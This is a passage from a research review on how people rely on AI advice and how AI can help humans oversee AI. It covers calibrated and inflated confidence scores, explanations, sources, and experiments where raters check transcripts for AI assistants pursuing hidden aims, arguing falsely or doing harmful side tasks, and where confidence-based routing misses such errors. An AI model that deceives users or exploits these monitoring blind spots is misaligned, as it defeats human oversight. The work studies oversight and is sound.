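No score format reduced overreliance. When the AI disagreed with people's correct answers, they gave up those answers in 44% of cases with no score, 50% with the raw score, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with frequencies. These differences could easily be due to chance. People were right 53% of the time before seeing the AI's answers and 67% afterward, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

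The AI's raw confidence scores were also a poor guide to where people could help. Of its three errors, the AI was most confident (94%) in the one that 86% of participants had avoided, and least confident (64%) in the one that 88% of them had also made. Someone who checked only the least confident of the three answers would have been checking the one where people could help least.

### Scores that exaggerate

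*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that a calibrated score may not be the best one to show. Participants dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm and guessed people's incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right on 78% to 90% of the questions, depending on the task, while individuals were right on 64% to 73%. Yet people adjusted their responses only about half the time after seeing the advice.

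The researchers therefore inflated the confidence without changing the recommended answer. If L is the log-odds of the original confidence, log(p / (1 − p)), the confidence shown was

1 / (1 + exp(−(αL + β))).

If α and β were both set to 1, for example, a confidence of 60% would appear as 80%, and no displayed confidence would be below 73%. Vodrahalli and colleagues chose the actual values by simulating people's responses with a model fitted to earlier participants' behaviour.

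New participants in Britain did better with the inflated scores than with the original ones, by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The overall gain in accuracy was statistically significant when the researchers pooled these results with those from American participants.

Exaggerating the AI's confidence worked because people were underusing advice that was better than their own judgement. It did not direct their attention to errors, because it also made wrong answers look more certain. In the fitted model, people were most likely to adjust their response when the advice was confidently wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. Its benefit would also shrink or reverse where the person is better than the AI, which is where a warning matters most.

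### What a calibrated score leaves out

Calibrated scores may also have a weak effect because people have information the score leaves out. A score of 60% may be accurate on average across patients whose accounts point in opposite directions. A doctor who has heard those accounts needs to know how to combine them with the score, and calibration does not ensure that any sensible way of doing so will work.

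Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez made this precise in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). Let a be the AI's confidence that the answer is yes, and h the person's. If both are at least as high in one situation as in another, yes ought to be at least as likely there. The *maximum alignment error* is the largest violation of that rule:

max [P(yes | a, h) − P(yes | a′, h′)], over all pairs with a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′.

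When the error is above zero, "yes" can become less likely to be correct even though neither party has become less confident in it. A person who follows the natural rule of leaning towards "yes" as confidence rises may then not always be able to make the best decision, even with a perfectly calibrated AI.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the theory in a card game with 703 people. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The player then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. The AI's probabilities were calibrated by design, but the researchers controlled which cards the players saw.

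Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance of red for two equally common kinds of pile, one 80% red and the other 40% red. A fair sample would help the player tell them apart. In the group with the worst alignment, the researchers biased the sample towards the AI's number by making one colour four times as likely to appear as it should be. The 80% pile would then look about half red, and the 40% pile nearly three quarters red. A player who leans towards red when the cards look redder would favour red in the 40% pile instead of the 80% pile, even though the AI's estimate is correct on average.

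Alignment made a substantial difference for players whose first guess was the worse colour. In the two better-aligned groups, these players ended with the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often.

The researchers also tried to repair the poorly aligned score by *multicalibration*, which here means adjusting it to be accurate at each level of the player's own confidence. This improved final guesses by only about two points, and the evidence was strong only for players whose first guess had been right. The adjustment required data from 302 other players, and a hospital would likewise need records of how confident its doctors were before they saw the AI's score. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can make the best decision rule easier to learn from experience.

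### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test with professionals. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients, with and without the AI's estimate of the probability of disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, used only the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

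The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its prediction with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probability moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to it but did not make the estimates more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines opposite effects. The AI's probability improved radiologists' diagnoses when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. It worsened them when the AI was uncertain, even though an uncertain score should act as a warning to rely on one's own judgement. The AI also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a disease was absent.

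Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The second mistake can make decisions worse because it counts the same evidence twice. Underweighting alone could not have done damage, because giving a useful signal even a little weight improves a decision.

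Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and the same faint shadow on an X-ray leads both the radiologist and the AI to estimate 30%. If neither has found anything else, the right estimate is still 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's figure as new evidence would arrive at 62%, and one who gives it half the weight of new evidence would arrive at 46%. A moderate AI score can therefore lead a radiologist with a reasonable doubt to order an unnecessary follow-up.

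*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports that people give AI advice too little weight, both in a new experiment and in a reanalysis of the radiologists' data. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the same data using 15 findings per X-ray instead of the two main ones, and found that accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists who were equally accurate on their own, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. This association does not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would produce the same gain.

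*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested an intervention that calibrated people's confidence in their own predictions. Afterward, when they disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever party was more confident, and made fewer errors caused by misplaced self-confidence. However, Peng and colleagues proved that following the more confident party is not always safe.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists' mistakes in using the AI's confidence scores can be corrected, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. On this view, a hospital should use the scores to decide who reads an X-ray and usually not show them to the radiologist.

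### Doubtful phrases and highlighted code

A chatbot can express doubt in words instead of numbers. A survey of earlier work in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some forms of verbal doubt and highlighting helped people decide when to rely on a model, while others did not. Doubtful phrases can warn people only about the answers that contain them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models tend to sound fluent and confident and cannot reliably express uncertainty. An error in a blind spot may therefore sound the same as a right answer.

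In a long output, a single score or phrase also leaves the user to find the faulty part. Highlighting can point to it. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of highlighting with none. Thirty programmers corrected code that Codex, an early code-writing model, had produced for three short problems. One kind of highlighting marked the tokens (words or symbols) to which Codex had given the lowest probability, and the other marked those a programmer was most likely to change.

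Programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes when the likely edits were highlighted, but highlighting the low-probability tokens gave no benefit. In one example, the low-probability method marked a function name that was unusual but not necessarily wrong, while the other method marked a line with a 1 that should have been a −1. A model may give a low probability to each of many equally good names and a high probability to a wrong number, so its probabilities reflect how many ways there are to continue as well as how likely an error is.

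The successful highlights were based on data that a real tool would lack. The researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the code, with six working on each problem, and recorded the share who changed each token. The experiment therefore shows that well-placed highlights can help people, but not that software can place them well in new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general version of the tool on large records of programmers' edits, but it could still miss novel failures.

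### Explanations

An explanation should let people judge an AI's answer by the reasoning behind it. Early experiments seemed to support this, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone would have done better than people working with it. In one study, people identifying fake reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with an AI that explained itself, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation that only persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have produced the same improvement.

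Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that blindly agreeing with the AI would bring little benefit. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

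On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88%. Results were similar on the other tasks. Every team of people and AI was more accurate than either alone, but explanations didn't significantly help. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

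Bansal's strong results with a confidence score seem to conflict with those of Cao and colleagues. One likely reason is that Bansal's participants learned the right answer after each of 50 reviews and could work out how far to trust the AI, while Cao's participants received no feedback. Bansal's experiment also had no team that saw the AI's answer without a score, so the effect of the score itself is unknown.

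Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. Participants always saw the case for the AI's answer, and when the AI was not confident, they also saw the case for the second most likely answer. As intended, people agreed with doubtful answers less often, but the teams did not become significantly more accurate. To benefit from disagreeing with the AI, people had to find the right answer themselves, and the explanations may not have helped them do that. The explanations also gave no warning when the AI was confident but wrong.

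These experiments used older classifiers and short highlighted passages, but a modern language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. Kim and colleagues tested such arguments on 308 people, who each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. ChatGPT had written the explanations in advance, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether people saw an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

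| What people saw with the answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations increased agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong, and did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

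Contradictions inside an explanation did help. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that implied about half. When Theta's answer was wrong, people were right 30% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself and 17% of the time if it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in three of the 12 wrong explanations, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

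### Sources

When no explanation was shown, sources had the effect a warning should have: they raised agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones. Sources let people check a claim without relying on the model's own confidence or reasoning, so they could expose errors the model states confidently as well as those it states with doubt.

Most participants, however, never clicked on a link (189 of 308). When the AI's answer was wrong, participants were right 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they did not. They also spent about twice as long on the questions where they clicked. These figures do not isolate the effect of reading a source, since people chose when to click and may have clicked when they were already suspicious. The links were real and mostly accurate. Fabricated or irrelevant sources might make a wrong answer look more credible to people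 who never open them.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the AI is right and how much its errors matter. In the experiment, adding the explanation raised people's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the explanation would raise overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would be about 74% with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. But people would catch fewer of the model's errors with the explanation, so sources alone would be better for someone checking an AI's work for errors.

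### Errors that carry no warning

Warnings on some answers can change how people treat the answers that have none. Human-factors researchers use the word *complacency* for the tendency to monitor a usually reliable system less carefully, and Ibrahim and colleagues list it among the proposed causes of overreliance. A good warning signal makes complacency more tempting because the unmarked answers contain fewer errors.

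In the worked example, an AI makes 130 errors in 1,000 items, and a signal flags 200 items that contain 80 of the errors. Without the flags, a reviewer who reads everything encounters an error about once in every eight items. Among the 800 unflagged items, the rate is only one in 16. When errors are rare, careful attention seldom turns one up, and long runs of correct answers make it reasonable to expect the next one to be correct too.

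Suppose the flags lead the reviewer to correct more of the errors in the flagged items and to accept most of the other answers after a quick look:

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected in the 200 flagged items | 43 | 56 |
| Errors corrected in the 800 other items | 27 | 10 |
| Right answers spoiled | 150 | 60 |
| Total right | 790 | 876 |

The flags raise the total number of correct items by 86, but only because the reviewer wrongly changes fewer right answers. The reviewer corrects fewer errors with the flags, 66 instead of 70. A study that measured only overall accuracy would miss this drop and report a clear success. If the unflagged errors include the most dangerous ones, the flags have made the review less safe.

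Some people treat low confidence as a warning and accept any answer above a threshold. Of the 409 written accounts that Bansal and colleagues analysed from their experiment, 90 mentioned using the AI's confidence, and 24 of those described a threshold, ranging from 65% to 100%. One participant, referring to the AI by its name, Marvin, wrote, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it". Anyone who follows such a rule will miss every error the AI makes above the threshold, even those that would have been easy to spot.

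Accepting unmarked answers can still improve accuracy on average. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did better when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. The hotel-review experiment by Cabrera and colleagues showed a similar benefit on ordinary reviews. Neither result shows whether people caught the few errors among the reassuring answers.

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at those errors. When a wrong answer came with a consistent explanation, with no contradiction to reveal the error, people were right only 17% of the time, compared with about 27% when a wrong answer came with no explanation. Explanations can thus expose some errors while making others harder to catch. This finding comes from difficult questions on which most people had no relevant knowledge.

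Hospital records can show how much radiologists still read unflagged cases, but not how well this works. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used software to detect blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists agreed with the software on 97% of the scans it marked as clear and overruled it on the rest. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year. These rates don't show who was right, so the drop could reflect justified trust, complacency or both. Only an independent reading of the unflagged scans would show how many clots both the software and the radiologists had missed.

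To test for neglect directly, researchers would have to give two groups the same unflagged errors and show only one group warnings on other items. If the warned group caught fewer of the unflagged errors, the warnings would be the likely cause. The researchers would need to know in advance where the errors are.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put plausible falsehoods into a chatbot's replies, without showing any warnings, while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip. People who accepted more of the falsehoods tended to skip the task instructions at the start, copy whole passages and return repeatedly to the chatbot's replies. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the falsehood anyway. Those who accepted fewer read the task carefully and edited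 what they pasted. Software could in principle detect these habits and prompt people to check unflagged text, but the study found only correlations, so it does not show that such prompts would work.

### Asking for the person's answer first

One proposed remedy is to use *cognitive forcing functions*. Some hide the AI's answer until the person has given their own, while others delay it or show it only on request. They aim to make people think about every case, including those that carry no warning. The best-known test is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021. Cao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which forcing functions significantly reduced people's acceptance of wrong recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the 2021 work for the finding that people less inclined to effortful thinking are more likely to overrely on AI.

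People who answer before seeing an AI's suggestion can still be led to abandon a right answer. All the participants in Cao's experiment answered first. Across the four groups, the AI's suggestions contradicted 86 right answers, and participants abandoned 46 of them. No comparison group saw the AI's suggestion first, so answering first may still have lowered the rate.

Liu and colleagues warn that forcing functions can also cause the opposite error, leading people to reject good advice, and can add to their mental effort. People who have committed to an answer may defend it whether or not it is right. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, people often kept a wrong first judgement despite correct advice, which suggests that the danger is real.

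Evidence from radiology also gives reason for caution. In one of the three designs that Agarwal and colleagues used, radiologists read each X-ray without the AI before reading it again with the AI's prediction. The researchers found no evidence that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality.

First readings take a lot of time, because the person has to do the whole task in every case. The radiologists in that experiment spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. At that rate, first readings of 1,000 X-rays would take about 46 hours, while reading only 200 that a router selected would take about nine.

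A person's first answer is worth recording even if they later abandon it, because it shows whether they disagreed with the AI before seeing its answer. A disagreement can send the case to a second reader, as in the tiebreak procedure of Berger and colleagues. First answers also supply the data on unaided human accuracy that a deferral rule needs. A team that cannot collect them on every case could collect them on a random sample that includes unflagged cases. Comparing those answers with the final decisions would show how often people were right on their own and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

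## Experiments in checking AI output: fact-checking, unsafe actions and deception

Most of the experiments on warnings used quiz questions, photographs or old X-rays. In three linked studies, people instead checked the work of AI systems, including factual claims, plans for robots, and conversations in which an assistant may have been deceiving someone. The studies also combined routing with help for the person who receives the case. Rishub Jain co-led the first of the three, at Google DeepMind, and led the other two.

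The wider aim is to use AI to help people oversee increasingly powerful AI systems. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) call this *amplified oversight*, and it is also known as scalable oversight. Earlier results were mixed. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who could consult an unreliable chatbot did much better than both the chatbot and people working alone. In 2024, OpenAI reported on CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in computer code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

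### Fact-checking a chatbot's sentences

Jain and colleagues collected 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human examples of fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict became its confidence.

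The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The human raters were 475 online workers with no special skill in fact-checking. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

The researchers then replaced the AI's verdict with the raters' majority vote on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the raters on 71.3%, so the replacement added about 30 right answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The AI's accuracy was 27 points lower on these sentences than on the full set, while the raters' was only 9 points lower.

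This gain took about 1,500 ratings, with five or six raters checking each of 280 sentences, or some 60 hours at the raters' average speed. Most of the AI's errors would still go unchecked under this rule, because about 125 of its roughly 236 errors were in answers given with more than 62% confidence, which nobody would review.

The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it gave nearly the highest accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences they used to measure the gain. A cut-off chosen this way beats the others partly by luck, so the gain would probably be smaller on new sentences. The reported significance test does not account for this choice. A range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone, which is reassuring. Later groups of raters produced similar gains, but they judged the same sentences against the same AI answers, so they did not test the cut-off on new material.

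### Evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help raters judge sentences on which its confidence was low. Ten separate groups judged these sentences. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output along with warnings that it might be misleading. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The 45% figure is an estimate based on the other published figures.

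| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The verdict pulled raters towards the AI's answer whether or not it was right. The AI was wrong on about four in ten of these sentences, so the harm cancelled most of the benefit. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. This is probably because a quotation can be accurate and relevant even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Raters still have to decide what the quotation implies, so they don't adopt the AI's mistake in reasoning.

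Search results and quotations together were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Their lead over the full output could be due to chance, but the full output clearly did harm when the AI was wrong. Search results alone barely changed accuracy (68.7%), which suggests that the AI's useful contribution was selecting the relevant passages.

Another group of raters saw two versions of the AI's output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This simple form of debate neither helped nor misled them, and they were right 64.9% of the time. The test of debate was weak because the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides and the raters had twice as much text to read as in any other condition.

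The best form of help depends on which cases reach the rater. If raters responded the same way to other sentences, showing the full output would lead to higher accuracy than showing only quotations on any set where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on nearly 88% of the full set. A team that compared the two displays on all its sentences might therefore choose the full output, then use it on the low-confidence sentences, where it works worse. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers should test help on the cases their router will send to people.

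Paying raters for accuracy did not stop the AI's verdict from misleading them. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by being right at least 80% of the time. Unaided raters with this incentive were right more often on sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters on those sentences. The quotations no longer gave a significant advantage, an early sign that they were less useful to people who were already trying hard.

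### How much of the gain came from practice

To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers repeated the quotation experiment and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Replacing the AI's verdict with this vote raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, two percentage points above the result with unaided raters.

That comparison mixes the effects of the quotations and of practice, because many of the later raters had done the task before. Another round of experiments with the same pool of raters helps separate the two. Individual raters' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

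| Who judged the 280 sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| Early raters, unaided | 89.3% |
| Mixed pool, with quotations | 91.3% |
| Practised raters, unaided | 90.3% |
| Practised raters, with quotations | 90.5% |
| Practised raters, with full output and confidence | 88.9% |

So practised raters with no help from the AI account for one of the two points. They may account for more, since their majority votes drew on fewer ratings per sentence. The earlier comparison between separate groups gives a similar estimate for the quotations, since a rise from 67.3% to 73.3% on 280 sentences adds about 0.9 points across all 1,918. The quotations probably helped people who were new to the task, but they added almost nothing for people who had practised.

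The AI's selection may have helped newcomers because they did not yet know how to search for good evidence and would have missed it. Experienced raters could find the same passages themselves, and the full output with confidence scores lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The benefit of routing lasted, since practised raters added 2.6 points to the AI's score without help. But individual accuracy rose by more than seven points during one research project, so the records of human accuracy used to fit a router can quickly go out of date.

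### A wider range of tasks

Xu and colleagues tested whether routing also works on other material. Their 1,886 items included questions about long stories, reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science and fact searches, as well as 306 transcripts in which raters had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and 420 online workers together gave at least three answers per item.

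The researchers left out 300 simple factual questions because the model got almost all of them right. They fitted the confidence scores and cut-offs on 40% of the remaining items and measured the results on the other 952, which avoids the problem with the cut-off in the fact-checking study.

The model was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the human majority on 49.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, a gain of four items over the model alone. Three of the four were fact searches and one was a science question. On the fact searches alone, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%. That gain is the same size as DeepMind's, but three items are far too few to confirm it.

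The study had almost no chance of establishing such a small gain. Xu and colleagues had aimed for at least 1,500 items, enough to detect an effect as large as the one at DeepMind, but only 952 were left for the test and the effect was much smaller. They put the study's statistical power at 5.4%, so it would detect a true gain of 0.4 points about 5% of the time, which is about how often a conventional test gives a false positive when there is no effect. The result is therefore compatible with no gain and with a gain somewhat larger than 0.4 points.

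The opportunity was 8.9%, so an oracle router could have added almost nine points. The actual routers chose the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of items, partly because people were rarely the better choice. On the 122 test items where the model was least confident, the human majority was right 35.2% of the time and the model 37.7%. Low confidence in this experiment mostly identified questions that were hard for both people and the model, whereas in the fact-checking study people led the AI by 11 points on low-confidence sentences.

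### Deception and confident errors

People had more to contribute when checking transcripts for possible deception. In some transcripts, an assistant tried to steer a user towards an action that served a hidden aim. In others, an assistant argued for false answers, or an agent pursued a harmful side task while doing routine office work. People were better at detecting social manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the model was better at detecting technical threats and actions that departed from instructions.

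A router could not use the model's confidence to choose which transcripts to send to people. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating confidence, and all of them had an AUROC of about 0.5 on these tasks, no better than chance. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81 on a sample from all the tasks.

Some of the model's apparent confident errors may be errors in the answer key. In the office-work transcripts, which contributed most to the chance-level result, an agent was labelled deceptive only if its harmful side task succeeded. A model that correctly called a failed attempt suspicious would therefore be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who used transcripts from the same source, found a case in which the model accurately described the harmful action but was still marked wrong. With better labels, the model's confidence might prove more informative, but nobody has yet shown this.

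### Suggested answers and divided tasks

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the low-confidence items. In *top-2 assistance*, raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

Most of that gain came from items the model got right, where raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the model got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers describe this as overreliance, because raters adopted a suggested answer 61% of the time even when the model was wrong. On average, the suggestions did not make raters less accurate on items the model got wrong, but they did turn a correct human majority into a wrong one on 15 of the 191 items in the low-confidence set.

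Suggestions worked best when they were easy to check. A suggested answer to a question about a long story gave raters something specific to look for in the text. On tedious logic puzzles, raters were tempted to accept a wrong suggestion instead of solving the puzzle themselves.

*Subtask delegation* is meant to use human effort more selectively. The model divides a question into smaller ones, answers those on which it is at least 80% confident and leaves the rest to a human rater. It then combines all the answers into a final one. On average, the model created about nine subtasks per item and left a fifth of them to the rater.

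The method suits questions that require several separate facts, because a rater can look up each missing one. On 20 fact searches, raters using it got 11 right, compared with nine for unaided raters. But on 12 graduate-level science questions, they got only one right, compared with six for unaided raters. Those questions required expert judgement about several constraints at once, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to intermediate answers that were wrong.

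On the 17 deception items, every final answer was wrong. The model had divided the conversations by subject matter and left out the question it was supposed to answer. It split one conversation, in which an assistant pursued a hidden aim, into ten subtasks about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model was confident about most such subtasks, so it requested very little human input. The method was meant to direct human attention to what the model was unsure about, so it could not reveal that the model was asking the wrong questions.

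### Unsafe plans and other safety tasks

Shi and colleagues published a larger test in October 2026, using 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse, whether an assistant's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements. The human answer to each item was the most common of three answers. The main AI models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

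People were nearly as accurate as Sonnet, getting 62.5% of items right compared with 65.3%, while an oracle router would have reached 78.0%. The researchers had chosen tasks that left room for improvement. They required a screening model to score below 70% and rejected several benchmarks on which models were almost perfect. The result therefore shows that people can add a lot where AI still struggles, but it is little evidence of how common such tasks are.

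People could help catch unsafe robot plans that Sonnet misses. Among the plans that described specific objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe ones that people accepted. However, people also refused 15 safe plans that Sonnet accepted.

The researchers tried 260 set-ups, each combining a dataset, a confidence signal, a way of calibrating it and a pairing of people with a model. They tested several routing rules in each set-up and kept the one that did best on the test items. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI.

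Choosing the best rule after seeing the results makes routing look better than it would be in use. But the standard was demanding, because it assumed that a team already knew whether people or the AI would do better on each dataset. Results pooled across datasets are a little more encouraging. On the 3,163 test items, routing between Sonnet and unaided people was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet and 64.6% for people. The gain was statistically significant without adjusting for the study's many comparisons, but it was less than a tenth of what an oracle router would have added.

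Many of the missed chances for people to correct the AI were in the safety tasks. In the robot and deception datasets, about 59% of the AI errors that people could have corrected got past three routers. One router used agreement among repeated answers, and the other two used the content of the question. In the other five datasets, all three routers missed only 3% to 4%. On 39 unsafe robot plans that people judged correctly, Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times, so the level of agreement didn't indicate an error.

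The content-based routers also tested whether failure patterns carry over to new tasks. Shi and colleagues used the patterns that Xu and colleagues had found to write routing instructions, such as to send social manipulation to people and technical auditing to AI. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, applied these instructions to each question. Average accuracy across datasets was about one point lower than with the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about five points on deceptive messages and fell by about seven on questions about cultural knowledge. Some of the patterns may have been specific to the older model and tasks that Xu and colleagues studied.

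### Help that removed human corrections

Shi and colleagues tested revised versions of both kinds of help. Sonnet now suggested three answers in random order, without confidence scores, so that raters would be less inclined to accept its top answer. Gemini divided tasks into subtasks and explained how each related to the overall question.

| | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
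| Human accuracy when the AI was wrong, unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Human accuracy when the AI was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change in human accuracy when the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Opportunity, unaided | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Opportunity, with help | about 7% | about 8% |

Overall human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7% with suggested answers and to 64.5% with subtasks, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors.

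Offering several answers did not lead raters to consider the alternatives carefully. On deceptive messages, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 11% of raters who picked a suggestion picked the right one. When questions were split into subtasks, raters often had little to do except review the model's work. On cultural knowledge questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

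The study does not establish that the help caused the decline. The researchers recruited people for each condition in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. All the unaided judgements of the robot plans came from just 11 people, so a few unusually careful raters could have made a noticeable difference.

The assistants were also weaker than the models whose errors the study counted. The assistants could not search the web, but those models could on the fact searches and cultural questions. Raters with suggested answers scored 26 points lower on fact searches than unaided raters, and this gap may reflect the assistant's lack of web search more than the effect of suggested answers in general.

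Still, the pattern suggests that the help was a cause. The assisted groups' accuracy fell where the AI was wrong and rose where it was right, as one would expect if people were following the AI. If these groups had contained worse raters, their accuracy should have fallen on all kinds of items. In the fact-checking study, the groups that saw the AI's reasoning and verdict showed the same pattern.

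### Why the results differed

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items tested | 1,918 | 952 | 3,163 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| Routing to unaided people | 89.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |
| Separate items for fitting the router | No | Yes | Yes |

In the fact-checking study, a signal found many of the AI's errors, and people could correct them. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence identified errors reasonably well outside the deception tasks, but people did no better than the model on the flagged items. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people could correct many errors, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to where the errors were (AUROC 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini).

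The task explains part of the difference. A rater who doubts a factual claim can look it up, so people can correct errors without already knowing the subject. Graduate-level science and subtle deception are not as easy to check. In the two later studies, fact searches also gained the most from routing to unaided people. Accuracy on them rose from 81.2% to 86.2% with Sonnet, but by only 0.4 points with Gemini, which was already right 89.2% of the time.

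The confidence scores also differed. In the fact-checking study, the AI ran a new web search for each of its 50 attempts, so disagreement among them could be a sign that the available evidence was mixed. Shi and colleagues compared only five answers per item, and a model that misreads a conversation may misread it the same way every time.

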